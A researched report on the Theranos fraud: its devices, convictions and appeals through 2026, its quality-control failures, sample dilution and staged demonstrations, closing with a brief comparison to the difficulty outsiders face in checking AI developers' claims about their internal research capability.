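# Theranos: how a failing technology was hidden behind trade secrecy, and whether an AI developer could do the same

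## Theranos, its promise and its end

Theranos was a private company in Silicon Valley that set out to run blood tests on a few drops from a pricked finger. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and led it until 2018, the year it closed. The company sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies, raised several hundred million dollars from private investors and became one of the best-known start-ups in the United States. Its own machine never did what Holmes and her second-in-command, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, told investors it did. Separate federal juries convicted them of fraud in 2022, and an appeals court upheld both convictions in 2025.

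### The blood, the tests and the machines

In an ordinary blood test, a needle draws blood from a vein in the arm into one or more tubes. A laboratory then runs assays on this venous sample. An assay is a chemical procedure that measures one substance, such as glucose or a pregnancy hormone, and the machine that runs assays is called an analyzer.

A fingerstick sample is much smaller, a few drops from a pricked finger, and Theranos designed a miniature tube, the "nanotainer", to hold it. Holmes promised hundreds of tests from those drops, with faster and more accurate results than an ordinary laboratory's, at a lower price. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) opens *USA v. Holmes*, the opinion that upheld the convictions, with the slogan "one tiny drop changes everything."

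Theranos staff did develop some 300 assays for small samples. But an assay needs a machine to run it, and only 12 of the 300 ever ran on the analyzer the company had built for the purpose. Someone who heard that Theranos had "developed" hundreds of tests could easily mistake the chemistry for the whole system.

Theranos's machines go by several names. The Edison was the earlier device and the only one of its own that Theranos ever used to test patients. Nguyen notes that people at the trials also called it the 3.5, the Edison 3.5 or the TPS, for Theranos Proprietary System. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, called it the earlier-generation TSPU. Theranos intended its later device, the miniLab, to run many kinds of test in one box. The labels 4.0 and 4s refer to that later generation.

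The laboratory also had commercial analyzers from other manufacturers. Theranos altered some of them to accept fingerstick samples and ran others unmodified. Phrases like "the Theranos device" are therefore ambiguous. Laboratory workers who complained about the device usually meant the Edison, while an investor on a tour might have sat in a room with either an Edison or a miniLab.

### From the founding to the closure

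Balwani joined in 2009 and later became president and chief operating officer. He oversaw the laboratory that tested patients and was the main contact for the retail chains. He and Holmes were a couple from 2004 to 2016. Both trials involved disputes over who had made which decisions, though Holmes conceded that "ultimately all roads" led to her as chief executive.

In 2010 Theranos agreed with Walgreens and the supermarket company Safeway to offer its tests in their stores. The plan at Walgreens was to test customers in the pharmacies using Theranos's own device. The public launch at Walgreens came more than three years later, in September 2013.

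By then the company badly needed money. Its corporate controller testified that it had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and that its net losses in those years were $57 million and $92 million. In November 2013 Balwani told Holmes that $15 million in cash remained. Theranos was spending up to $2 million a week, and at that rate the cash would have lasted less than two months.

New investors filled the gap by buying shares in two rounds, one in late 2013 and one in 2014. They relied on financial claims that Nguyen compares with the company's accounts. One investor received documents projecting a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015. Another testified that Holmes and Balwani told him Theranos had already earned $200 million in revenue from the Department of Defense. Theranos reported total income of $1,944,948 to the tax authorities for 2015.

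The SEC alleged that Theranos raised more than $700 million from late 2013 to 2015, in a civil complaint that the company and Holmes settled in 2018 without admitting the allegations. Prosecutors gave a figure of over $800 million from dozens of investors in a 2025 filing, quoted by Mealey's in *Government Says Theranos' Holmes Is Not Eligible For Sentence Reduction* (2025). Both figures are well above the losses the criminal court used.

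In October 2015 the Wall Street Journal began publishing reports on problems inside Theranos's laboratory and on how little its technology could do. Federal inspectors also arrived unannounced that year. Theranos stayed open until 2018, the year a grand jury first indicted Holmes and Balwani.

### Charges and verdicts

The indictment contained twelve counts, ten for wire fraud and two for conspiracy, meaning an agreement to commit wire fraud. In American law, wire fraud is a scheme to get money or property by deception using electronic communications, such as a phone call or bank transfer. Six of the counts concerned six individual investors, one concerned the conspiracy to defraud investors, and the other five concerned patients.

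Judge Edward Davila separated the trials after Holmes disclosed allegations that Balwani had abused her during their relationship. Davila presided over both. Holmes's trial began in late 2021 and Balwani's in early 2022, and each lasted nearly four months.

| Counts | Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to defraud investors, 2010 to 2015 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 2 | Conspiracy to defraud patients, 2013 to 2016 | Not guilty | Guilty |
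| 3–5 | Wire fraud, investors who bought in late 2013 | Jury undecided | Guilty |
| 6–8 | Wire fraud, investors who bought in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud, patients | Dropped by prosecutors | Guilty |
| 10–12 | Wire fraud, patients | Not guilty | Guilty |

No jury found that Holmes defrauded patients, although people often say one did. The patient charges rested on advertisements that praised the tests' accuracy, price and reliability. Patients testified at both trials. One said that she had tested positive for HIV with Theranos and that two later tests showed she did not have the virus. The evidence tied Balwani to sending inaccurate results and buying advertisements in Arizona.

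The investor convictions also do not by themselves establish that the Edison failed. Prosecutors alleged false statements on seven subjects: what the device could do, the company's finances, staged demonstrations, the Walgreens partnership, work for the military, the use of other manufacturers' machines, and validation by drug companies. A jury could convict without finding all seven proved. Nguyen considered whether a laboratory director's testimony about the Edison's unreliability had been decisive, and answered that most of the alleged lies did not depend on it. Holmes could have misled investors about revenue, or about whose machines did the testing, even if the Edison had worked perfectly. The finding that it did not work rests separately on measurements and on the people who made them.

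### Sentences and appeals

Federal guidelines set the same range for both defendants, 135 to 168 months. Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months (eleven and a quarter years) and Balwani to 155 months (just short of thirteen years). For sentencing, he put the loss at $120 million. He then ordered them jointly to pay $452 million in restitution: $397 million to twelve investors and $54.5 million to Safeway and Walgreens.

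On appeal, they objected that the restitution equalled the investors' entire investment, which treated the shares as worthless once the fraud came out. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that Davila should have considered the shares' remaining value. But it upheld the amount because his own findings led to the conclusion that the investors had lost all their money. Its opinion of February 24, 2025, also affirmed the convictions and sentences.

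Much of the opinion concerns when testimony counts as expert opinion, a question that bears on any technical dispute. Former laboratory directors had told the juries, as ordinary witnesses describing their jobs, that the Edison gave unreliable results. Before an expert witness can testify, the judge must check that the opinion rests on sufficient data and sound methods. Nguyen held that parts of the directors' testimony were expert opinion and should have gone through that check. She called the error harmless because the directors would easily have qualified as experts and there was plenty of other evidence.

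Both defendants asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of judges. The court turned Holmes down in May 2025, and Ethan Baron of the Mercury News wrote that this left her with the Supreme Court or a presidential pardon. It turned Balwani down that December and issued an amended opinion on December 22. *Full 9th Circ. Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec Balwani's Appeal* (Atkins, 2025) reports that the judges now made clear there was "ample evidence" to convict him even if prosecutors had failed to correct a witness's testimony.

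At Balwani's trial, an investor testified that Holmes had said on a December 2013 conference call that military medical helicopters were already using Theranos devices. The investor had recorded the call, and on the recording Holmes speaks of the technology's "potential" to change survival rates on such helicopters. Holmes's jury heard the recording, but Balwani's did not. The recording was not entirely favorable to the defense, since Holmes also told investors on the call that Theranos had been doing a lot of work for special operations command. Still, the helicopter testimony was wrong, and Balwani based his last appeal on that error.

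That appeal was Supreme Court petition No. 25-1330, filed on May 21, 2026, and Holmes was not a party to it. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Balwani's lawyer, Jeffrey Coopersmith, wrote that the Ninth Circuit had found the testimony "actually false" and that prosecutors returned to the false account more than a dozen times in their closing arguments. He objected that the appeals judges still applied plain-error review, the demanding standard for complaints that the defense did not properly raise at trial. His second question was whether an appeals court may excuse the lack of a check on expert testimony by citing the witnesses' credentials.

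The government waived its right to respond to Balwani's petition on June 9, according to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Ramesh Sunny Balwani, Petitioner v. United States* (2026), which lists the petition for the justices' conference of September 28. The justices declined to take the case, Law360 reported in *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*. Their refusal is not a ruling on his arguments, but it leaves his convictions and 155-month prison sentence in place.

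Holmes entered prison on May 30, 2023, and later applied for a shorter sentence under a guideline change that favors people with no criminal history. Prosecutors opposed the reduction, but Davila granted it on March 26, 2026. He took off one year, leaving ten and a quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elizabeth Holmes Gets a Year Knocked Off Her Prison Term* (2026). He added that the reduction did not diminish "the enormity of Holmes's crimes". Judging by the headline of InvestmentNews' *Federal court cuts Holmes sentence after finding no investor suffered hardship*, one finding behind the decision was that the investors could bear their losses.

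She has also asked the president to commute her sentence. The request was still pending in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes scheduled to move to halfway house in August 2027* (2026) reports that in September the Justice Department's victim notification system listed August 23, 2027 as the date she would move to a halfway house in Texas.

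### Judging a claim when the claimant holds the evidence

Walgreens had to decide whether to put Theranos's tests in its stores, investors had to value shares that had no public market price, and federal officials had to decide whether the laboratory was safe. All of them were judging a technical claim, and nearly everything that could confirm or refute it was inside Theranos: the machines, the test records and the employees who ran them. Even the criminal case did not fully overcome this. Coopersmith points out that prosecutors never obtained the company's main clinical database, with its patient results and quality checks, and so could not show it to the jury. He rightly raises this as a weakness in their case. It also shows how long a company's control of the evidence can last, since by then Theranos had been closed for years and prosecutors could subpoena its records.

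AI developers make claims that put outsiders in a similar position. Some of the most consequential are about internal research capability, meaning what a developer's AI systems, including unreleased ones, contribute to its own AI research. These systems may write code, suggest experiments or run them, and most of the evidence of their contribution stays inside the company.

A developer may gain by overstating or understating this capability. A high figure can attract investors and recruits, much as Holmes's projections did. A low figure can delay the safeguards, disclosures or outside scrutiny that a law or the developer's own safety policy requires above some level, and it can keep competitors from learning what is possible. Theranos had little reason to make the Edison look worse than it was, so the checks that failed there were all meant to catch exaggeration. Anyone checking an AI developer's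 figure also has to consider that the true one may be higher.

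## Measuring whether the devices worked

Anyone can test a blood analyzer without opening it, either by running samples of known value and checking the results, or by splitting one person's blood between the analyzer and a trusted machine and comparing the numbers. Theranos's laboratory staff tested the Edison this way while it was being used to test patients. In 2015, outside researchers ran a similar test on the service Theranos sold to the public.

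### Bias, precision and total error

Bias is the difference between a test's average result and the true value. If a sample contains 100 units of some substance and an analyzer reports 105 on average, the bias is 5%. Often nobody knows the true value exactly, so laboratories compare their average with that of a well-established reference method. *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory* (Gruber, Hausch and Mueller, 2024) describes another substitute, the average result from many laboratories that run the same control material on the same equipment.

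Precision is how closely results agree when the same sample is tested repeatedly. Twenty runs will give slightly different results, and their standard deviation (SD) measures how much they vary. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the SD divided by the average, expressed as a percentage.

A patient usually gets a single result, which contains both errors at once. *A 25-year Experience in Quality Assurance*, an account of laboratory methods in a long-running health study in Tehran, gives the standard way to combine them:

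total error = |bias| + 1.65 × CV

The bars mean that only the size of the bias counts, not its direction. The 1.65 comes from the bell curve, where about 95% of values lie below the average plus 1.65 standard deviations. Roughly 95% of single results should therefore fall within the total error of the true value.

A hypothetical analyzer with a bias of 5% and a CV of 15% would have a total error of 5 + 1.65 × 15, or about 30%. (These numbers are not measurements of a Theranos device.) The analyzer could easily report a sample with a true value of 100 as 85 or 125.

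Whether that is tolerable depends on the substance. Regulators publish limits for proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends identical samples to many laboratories and grades their results. *CMS Changes to Proficiency Testing Sept 2024* (2024), a notice from the accreditation organization ACHC, lists new US limits of 30% for testosterone and 18% for hCG, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, with a small fixed allowance at low levels. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2016), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, allowed 10% for total cholesterol. The invented analyzer would barely pass on testosterone. It would fail on hCG, where roughly a quarter of its results would miss by more than 18%, and it would be useless for cholesterol.

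The percentage limits for these hormones were introduced after Theranos had closed. The older criteria ACHC lists mostly allowed three standard deviations, which is a looser limit for tests on which laboratories' results differ.

### What a failed control means

A laboratory runs quality control because it cannot repeat a full accuracy study every morning. Erika Cheung, who joined Theranos as a laboratory associate straight from college, described the routine at trial. Before testing patients, she put a sample of known concentration into the machine, which should have returned a result within an acceptable range of that concentration.

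Laboratories commonly set the range at two standard deviations on either side of the mean. About 5% of a sound analyzer's control results will fall outside it by chance. Gruber and colleagues give the false-alarm rate as 4.6% with one control sample, 8.9% with two and 13.0% with three. A laboratory that checks twenty different tests with two controls each should therefore expect nearly two false alarms in every round. Because of this, Gruber and colleagues advise against rejecting a run by default on a single result outside two standard deviations.

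An analyzer can pass these checks and still be unreliable, because the limits usually come from the scatter in its own past results. The invented analyzer, with its CV of 15%, would have limits of about 30% on either side. It would pass more than nine checks in ten while giving hCG results that no doctor should rely on. A laboratory therefore also needs a limit based on how large an error would change a medical decision.

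When a control fails, Gruber and colleagues recommend repeating the test with a fresh vial of control material. If the second vial also fails, the laboratory should stop reporting patient results and find the cause. It should then retest earlier patients' samples in batches of ten, working backward until a whole batch needs no correction.

### The Edison's quality control record

Cheung worked at Theranos from October 2013 to April 2014 and saw a different procedure. *Startup Ethics*, an article on the conduct of Theranos's scientists and engineers, recounts her testimony about an order for a vitamin D test. The Edison failed quality control twice under the two-standard-deviation rule. An employee from the research laboratory then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's sample and sent out the result. Cheung said this happened often and that Theranos had no definition of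 an outlier.

An analyzer that is working properly and has correct limits should fail twice in a row about once in 500 tries. Deleting the most extreme points makes any machine look more precise than it is, which defeats the purpose of the check.

At Balwani's trial, Cheung said the overall failure rate was "one out of four". According to Nguyen, documents in evidence confirmed that the Edison failed often. It is unclear whether Cheung was counting single controls or whole runs, but chance is a poor explanation either way. A sound analyzer would fail one run in four by chance only if every run included about six controls.

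The defense cited a much smaller number. *Brief of Appellant Elizabeth A. Holmes* (Holmes, 2023) counts five Edison failures in Cheung's testimony to the first jury, and adds that Cheung took her worries to senior scientists but never to Holmes. Five failures would be much stronger evidence against the device if Cheung had run twenty controls than if she had run hundreds. Her one-in-four rate is more informative, though it was an extrapolation by a junior employee without statistical training.

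Her superior Mark Pandori, who directed the laboratory for a time and had earlier been chief microbiologist at San Francisco's public health laboratory, testified that controls failed notably more often on the Edison than on equipment he knew. He also said that when the laboratory ran the same tests on Edisons and on other manufacturers' machines, the results differed by amounts he considered large, though it took an expert to see that they were. This comparison is evidence about bias, which a control chart can miss.

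Adam Rosendorff, laboratory director from April 2013 to November 2014, testified that red cells burst during collection more often in fingerstick samples than in venous ones. Burst cells leak their contents into the sample, which interferes with many measurements, so some of the error may have arisen before the blood reached any machine.

### Das's review and the voided results

The most thorough review came after the Edison had stopped testing patients, which Holmes says happened in June 2015. She hired Kingshuk Das as laboratory director after the federal inspection later that year, and he spent nearly all his time responding to the inspectors. He reviewed the validation reports, which recorded the trials each test had to pass before use on patients, along with the quality control data and the distribution of patient results for 2014 and 2015.

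Das concluded that the Edison was "unsuitable for clinical use". Theranos told CMS in a written assessment that there was a "possible patient impact" for every test reported from the device. Das also told Holmes that, judging by the validation data, the instruments had apparently not performed from the beginning.

In one of his examples, according to the prosecutors' appeal brief (United States, 2023), he testified that the Edison had given women prostate results that should appear only in men. Recognizing this error took no statistics, because everyone knew roughly what the right answer was for those patients before the test began.

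Holmes blamed poor laboratory practice, an explanation Das found unsatisfying. Her explanation has some support, since the inspectors also found quality control failures in patient tests on modified analyzers, which means the Edison was not the laboratory's only problem. But sloppy daily work does not easily explain the bad data from validation, which came before routine testing, or the problems the assessment found across all the Edison's assays and over several periods.

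In March 2016 Theranos voided every patient result that the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015. The US government puts the number at 50,000 to 60,000, which is under 1% of the 8 million or more results Theranos produced in all, by Holmes's count.

Theranos voided all of those results because it could no longer tell the good ones from the bad. According to the company's assessment, the fraction actually affected and the size of any error were unknown. Das also found several occasions when the laboratory had reported patient results after an Edison had failed its control, which is hard to reconcile with Nguyen's statement that devices that failed were not used on patients.

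### The defense on accuracy

At trial and on appeal, Holmes's lawyers argued that the government had never properly measured the technology. Prosecutors had retained an outside blood-testing expert, Stephen Master, but did not call him to testify after Davila ordered a hearing on his methods. According to the lawyers, Das gave the only comprehensive analysis, and nobody could rerun his numbers because they used data from the clinical database, which had since been lost.

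The United States replied that Das had relied on several sources, especially the validation reports, which were available at trial. Das said he would never have signed those reports. Rosendorff had signed them, which the defense emphasized. Under cross-examination, Rosendorff also said that he had never offered a test he thought inaccurate or unreliable. But he testified that he had resigned partly because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust.

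Holmes also cites praise from inside the company, such as a 2008 report that called the Edison's results "excellent", and the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2015 approval of a Theranos test for herpes simplex virus. That approval covered one assay on the later generation of device, which Theranos never used to test patients, so it doesn't show how well the Edison measured a hormone or a vitamin.

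Das was one of the directors whose testimony Nguyen classed as partly expert opinion, in his case because his conclusion depended on a statistical analysis that no layperson could have made. His second review used the "sigma metric", which is the allowable error minus the bias, divided by the CV. The invented analyzer would score 0.9 on hCG. Gruber and colleagues call a score of 6 a sign of few errors and 3 a sign of many more. The trial judge had recognized that testimony about a sigma analysis would come close to expert opinion, and Nguyen saw no real difference between the skill it required and the skill required for the first review.

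Cheung, by contrast, had only read off whether a known sample passed or failed, and she testified that repeated failures led her to conclude something was wrong. The trial judge had compared her to a person who sees several toasters of the same model burn bread on ordinary settings and can suspect a fault without an engineering degree.

In calling the error over Das harmless, Nguyen also noted that Holmes had never asked for a hearing on the reliability of Das's opinions. The United States adds that Das did not testify against Balwani, whom a jury convicted on every count.

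"Harmless" here refers to the effect on the verdict. No court checked Das's statistics. His findings carry weight mainly because Theranos adopted them. Holmes approved the assessment before it went to the regulator, and her company voided the results. She argued on appeal that this was a voluntary precaution, which the rules of evidence would have barred as proof of guilt. Das testified that federal regulations required the voiding, and Nguyen held that the trial judge could reasonably treat it as an admission that the results had always been unreliable.

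### Patients with wrong results

The United States describes several patients in the case who received inaccurate results. One woman tested positive for HIV, but two later tests contradicted that result. Another woman's results indicated that she was about to miscarry, when she was carrying a healthy baby. A man's results pointed to late-stage prostate cancer that he did not have.

These cases show how a wrong result can harm a patient, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate. Any laboratory that reports millions of results will get some badly wrong, and even good HIV tests produce occasional false positives. The cases also aren't all evidence against the Edison. Balwani complained that the evidence against him included inaccurate tests from conventional machines, though he read the indictment as covering only Theranos's own technology. Nguyen answered that the charge covered inaccurate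 patient tests from any device. That resolved his complaint without establishing how much of the harm came from the Edison.

### An outside comparison

To estimate how often a laboratory makes errors, researchers have to choose the patients and tests before they see the results. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* used this approach to compare Theranos's public service with LabCorp and Quest, the two largest testing companies in the United States. Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, based mainly at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published the study in the Journal of Clinical Investigation in March 2016.

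Sixty healthy adults in Phoenix took part between July 24 and 31, 2015, according to the corrected dates from Kidd and colleagues. Each fasted, avoided exercise and gave blood four times within six and a half hours. At the first and last collections, clinic staff drew blood from a vein and split each draw into six sets of tubes for LabCorp and Quest. In between, the volunteers visited two Theranos outlets for fingersticks. The team ordered 22 common tests on every sample, mostly blood counts and measurements of cholesterol and other fats. With 14 samples per person, that made 18,480 possible results.

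| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible results | 2,640 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Results outside the laboratory's own normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The odds that Theranos flagged a result as abnormal were 1.6 times the odds at the other two laboratories (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 1.8). All three tested the same healthy people on the same day, so the people's health cannot explain the gap. But each laboratory set its own normal range, and a badly chosen range can produce extra flags even when the measurement is right.

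The cholesterol figures avoid that difficulty because they compare the measured values themselves. At a level of 200 mg/dL, LabCorp and Quest agreed to within 1.9%, while Theranos's results were 9.3% lower than theirs. If that gap is Theranos's bias, any CV above about 0.4% would push the total error over the 10% limit. Theranos's results were also 7.1% low for LDL cholesterol and 12.9% low for HDL, though the limit for HDL was 30%. Kidd and colleagues warned that differences between laboratories could lead doctors to start statins, which lower cholesterol, in patients who did not need them or to withhold them from patients who did.

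Theranos's triglyceride results and red cell counts agreed with those from LabCorp and Quest. Results for 15 of the 22 tests differed significantly among the three companies, and some of those differences were between LabCorp and Quest. Joel Dudley, a senior author, said in a Mount Sinai announcement that most of the variability was within clinically accepted ranges, but that several inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions.

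Theranos attacked the study at once. *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study* (Parloff, 2016) reports the company's complaint that drawing a large venous sample first could have spoiled the fingersticks that followed. Dudley and his co-author Eric Schadt replied that the venous draw came first only half the time. The published schedule only partly balances the order. It has one venous draw before the two fingersticks and one after, so the volunteers had already given venous blood when they reached the first Theranos outlet. Theranos also alleged a conflict of interest through a company linked to two of the scientists, who denied that the company was a competitor.

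A better objection was that the study had no gold-standard reference laboratory. LabCorp and Quest agreed closely on cholesterol, but two laboratories can share a bias. Frederick Kiechle, a pathologist Parloff interviewed, accepted this criticism but still thought the study was about as well organized as Theranos's secrecy allowed.

The study also could not measure Theranos's precision. LabCorp and Quest each received several tubes from the same draw, so any differences between those tubes' results came from the laboratory. Each Theranos sample came from a separate fingerstick at a different time, so differences between results could also reflect real changes in the volunteer's blood. Kidd and colleagues called the lack of repeat Theranos samples from the same draw a notable limitation.

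They also did not know which machine had run each sample. The differences could have come from the fingerstick, the handling of the samples on their way to California, the instrument, or some combination of these. If Theranos used modified analyzers, diluting the tiny samples to suit them could also have caused the differences.

Theranos probably did not use the Edison for the study's tests. It had stopped using the device on patients by July 2015, and the Edison had mainly run immunoassays, which use antibodies to detect substances such as hormones. Most of the study's tests were not immunoassays. The results are therefore evidence about the service that customers bought that month, and they neither confirm nor refute what Das found in the Edison's data. Theranos told The Verge that "all of the tests were run on Theranos technology", according to techyes' *Theranos comparison study labcorp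 quest diagnostics not reliable*, an apparent repost of The Verge's article. That description could also fit a commercial analyzer that Theranos had altered.

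## Finding out which machine produced each result

Theranos ran several times as many kinds of patient test on its modified analyzers as on the Edison. Customers couldn't tell which machine had been used, since either way they had a finger pricked and got a report from Theranos. Investors and Walgreens executives could see little more, because the company controlled which rooms they entered and what was in them.

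### Why Theranos modified other companies' machines

Theranos had planned to open at Walgreens with the miniLab. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2018), Holmes could tell as the September 2013 launch approached that the miniLab would not be ready. Engineers had not finished combining the different testing methods in one device, and scientists had not completed the checks a test needs before a laboratory uses it on patients. Holmes and Balwani used the Edison instead. It processed one sample at a time and could run only immunoassays, so it could not perform cholesterol, potassium or many other routine tests.

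The SEC alleged that, to fill the gap, they asked engineers in July 2013 to modify commercial analyzers that normally needed blood drawn from a vein. Staff then had two months to get as many fingerstick tests as possible working on the modified machines.

*Plaintiff* (Morris, 2017) describes a suit by Partner Fund Management, which had invested just over $96 million in Theranos in early 2014. The fund alleged that Theranos hid its purchases of machines from Siemens and others by buying them through a shell company, Protegic Procurement Company, and used the machines in fraudulent demonstrations. The fund based its claims partly on depositions from 22 former employees. Theranos answered that companies developing new technology commonly made such purchases and that it had not meant to deceive anyone.

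### Which machines ran which tests

The SEC counted how many tests each machine ran. *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* (Carreyrou, 2015), the first of the Wall Street Journal's reports, had earlier included a similar count for December 2014 from a former senior employee.

| What ran the test | SEC | Carreyrou's source |
|---|---|---|
| Edison | 12 | 15 |
| Modified analyzers, fingerstick samples | 50 to 60 | About 60 |
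| Standard equipment (the SEC includes tests sent to other laboratories) | More than 100 | About 130 |

The Edison ran all twelve tests at once for less than three months. Theranos (2015), a letter dated September 23 that later became a trial exhibit, lists when each test started and stopped on the Edison. The last two to start, for the hormones estradiol and prolactin, ran only from September to December 2014. The first four started in November 2013, about two months after the launch, so if the list is complete, the earliest Walgreens customers had nothing tested on a machine of Theranos's own design.

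In June 2014, when the list shows eight tests on the Edison, Fortune published a cover story by Roger Parloff, who later reported on the Mount Sinai study. The story credited Theranos with more than 200 tests "without the need of a syringe". In *How Theranos Misled Me*, Parloff (2015) reviewed his notes to find out how he had made the mistake. He had seen 214 tests on the company's website and assumed that all of them ran on its small-sample devices. As far as he could tell, Theranos had never disclosed using other companies' analyzers for the tests on its menu.

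Theranos disputed the figure of 15 in Carreyrou's article. A week later it said that it had been running more than 80 fingerstick tests in December 2014, all but "a few" of them on "proprietary technologies". The former employee's figures came to about 75 fingerstick tests, so the two accounts nearly agree if "proprietary technologies" includes a Siemens analyzer running a procedure that Theranos had written. The Arizona Attorney General's *Civil Complaint* uses "proprietary" this way when it refers to "proprietary, modified protocols on commercially available laboratory machines". A reader who thought "proprietary" meant that Theranos had built the machine would have been wrong about most of the 80 tests.

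### How the modification worked

One of the modified machines was the Siemens ADVIA 1800, a large laboratory analyzer, according to a 2016 Wall Street Journal article quoted in Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases "Only Lightly Redacted" Versions of Theranos Audits* (2016). This kind of analyzer draws the sample from a cup through a probe, which leaves some liquid behind. The cup therefore has to hold more than the tests use, and a few drops of blood from a finger may not be enough. Engineers can use a smaller cup to reduce the waste, or dilute the blood to increase its volume. Former employees said Theranos diluted its samples to reach the volume the ADVIA required.

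In *Bad Blood*, Carreyrou calls the procedure a "double dilution". Staff diluted the blood before putting it into the machine, which diluted it again as part of its normal operation. The machine's reading was therefore too low, and Theranos had to multiply it by the extra dilution factor to get the patient's result.

Multiplying the reading also multiplies any error in it. If C is the true concentration, D the extra dilution factor and e the error in the reading, then

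reported result = D × (C/D + e) = C + D × e

Theranos would not disclose its procedure, so this example assumes an extra fivefold dilution. If a patient's true level is 100 units, the machine should read 20 after dilution. If it reads 21, the laboratory reports 105, so an error of 1 unit becomes an error of 5. Suppose the machine's readings have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The extra dilution then raises the coefficient of variation (CV) at this level from 1% to 5% and the total error, assuming no bias, from 1.65% to 8.25%, which is most of the 10% that regulators allowed for cholesterol at the time.

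The calculation assumes that the error stays the same size as the reading falls. If the error shrinks in proportion, from 1 unit at 100 to 0.2 at 20, multiplying by five brings it back to 1, no larger than it was without dilution. Analyzers tend to behave this way in the middle of their range and less so near the bottom. The dilution step can also add error. If a technician or robot dilutes a sample 5.25 times instead of five, the reported result will be almost 5% low even if the machine measures the diluted sample perfectly.

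Three former employees told Carreyrou that Theranos's dilution also pushed samples below the range of concentrations for which the analyzer's manufacturer had approval. If that range is 10 to 500 units, for example, a patient at 40 units is within it, but diluting the sample fivefold brings it down to 8, where nobody has shown that the machine measures properly. The same is true for every patient between 10 and 50 units.

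Ordinary laboratories also dilute samples, but usually to bring a high concentration, such as that of a drug after an overdose, down into the range the machine can measure. Timothy Hamill, a laboratory medicine specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Carreyrou that diluting frequently is "poor laboratory practice". BetterWay, a later fingerstick company, told Albert, a writer for the trade magazine CAP Today, that it runs undiluted samples directly on its analyzers.

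Theranos gave different answers about whether it diluted samples. Its general counsel would not tell Carreyrou, calling the company's methods trade secrets. Holmes denied that month that it diluted samples before running them on traditional machines. BioSpace's *Federal Regulators Find Conditions at Theranos Lab That Pose "Immediate Jeopardy"* reports that, after the federal inspection, a spokeswoman said regulators had found nothing to support the allegation that a "dilution" protocol caused inaccurate results, which leaves open whether Theranos diluted samples.

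*Supplement to Expert Report of Stephen Master* (Master, 2021) gives figures for some tests that probably ran on modified analyzers. Master, the expert whom prosecutors never called, based them on Theranos's own comparisons of fingerstick and venous blood. Of the samples with normal potassium by an approved method, 6.2% came out dangerously high by fingerstick. For sodium and bicarbonate he used R², which is 1 when two sets of results lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. R² was 0.41 for sodium, against 0.84 when his own laboratory compared two established manufacturers' sodium tests. It was 0.07 for bicarbonate, so the fingerstick result gave almost no information about the patient's level.

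None of these three tests is among the twelve on Theranos's list for the Edison, which suggests they were run on the modified analyzers. How much of the error came from dilution is less clear, because burst red cells also raise potassium, and a fingerstick bursts more of them than a draw from a vein. The procedure did not ruin every test. Master found a reasonable straight-line relationship for chloride, although the fingerstick results ran low.

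### Demonstrations in which the device did no testing

Theranos deceived people by letting them believe that its own devices had run tests that were run on modified commercial analyzers. Modifying the analyzers was not fraud in itself. The deception was already happening before Theranos opened to the public. The SEC alleged that at demonstrations for Walgreens executives in July and August 2013, Holmes had employees put Edisons and miniLabs in the room where the visitors gave fingerstick samples, and that modified commercial machines then ran some of the tests.

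Daniel Edlin, a product manager who arranged many such visits, testified at Holmes's trial that under a "null protocol" the device ran without analyzing the sample in it, and that a separate "demo app" kept error messages off the screen. *Theranos devices ran 'null protocol' to skip actual demo for investors* (2021), Awesome Capital's repost of an Ars Technica report, covers his testimony. Nguyen likewise writes in the appeal opinion that important guests sat with an Edison or a miniLab running a null protocol while other manufacturers' machines tested some of their samples out of sight.

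Internal emails show how staff planned these demonstrations. In August 2013 Edlin wrote that they would probably collect samples, store them in the shipping container and "process them separately in the lab". A software developer recommended the demo app because it "shields protocol failures from the client". Santos's *Top 3 Insider Revelations At Holmes' Trial #13* also gives the defense's explanation that many demonstrations were meant to show the device's screen and controls, not to produce an accurate result. Edlin denied trying to deceive anyone and said that hiding errors gave the laboratory's experts time to check results before visitors saw them. This explanation would be fair if the hosts had told their guests that the machine in front of them was not testing their blood, but by Nguyen's account the guests believed that it was.

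In earlier demonstrations, Theranos showed investors its own device but a result from a different run. According to a passage from *Bad Blood* copied in *Notebook Export*, blood did flow through the device's cartridge, but staff couldn't be sure the device would produce a result. They had therefore recorded one on an occasion when it worked, and they showed the recording at the end.

Theranos also prepared for tours of its building. Edlin discussed the routes with Holmes beforehand, and partitions hid some areas from visitors. He said he once helped set up 10 to 15 miniLabs in a room next to the clinical laboratory, and that employees took them down after the visitors left. He learned only later that Theranos had never used the miniLab to test patients. The SEC alleged that Holmes led Walgreens executives past rows of miniLabs on a similar tour.

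In a June 2013 demonstration, Theranos tested a visitor's blood in New York and then again at its California laboratory, and the results differed. "The discrepancy will be a problem," Holmes wrote to her staff. Daniel Young, a senior scientist, told Edlin to change the reference ranges, the limits that mark a result as normal or abnormal. Edlin agreed at trial that this made a low result look normal, though he could not say what Young had intended.

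Some investors tried the service by taking a doctor's order to a Walgreens store. The SEC alleged that Holmes told employees to remove from these orders any test that Theranos could not do by fingerstick. An investor who would otherwise have needed a blood draw from the arm had only a finger pricked, and was misled about how many of the tests Theranos offered could be done that way.

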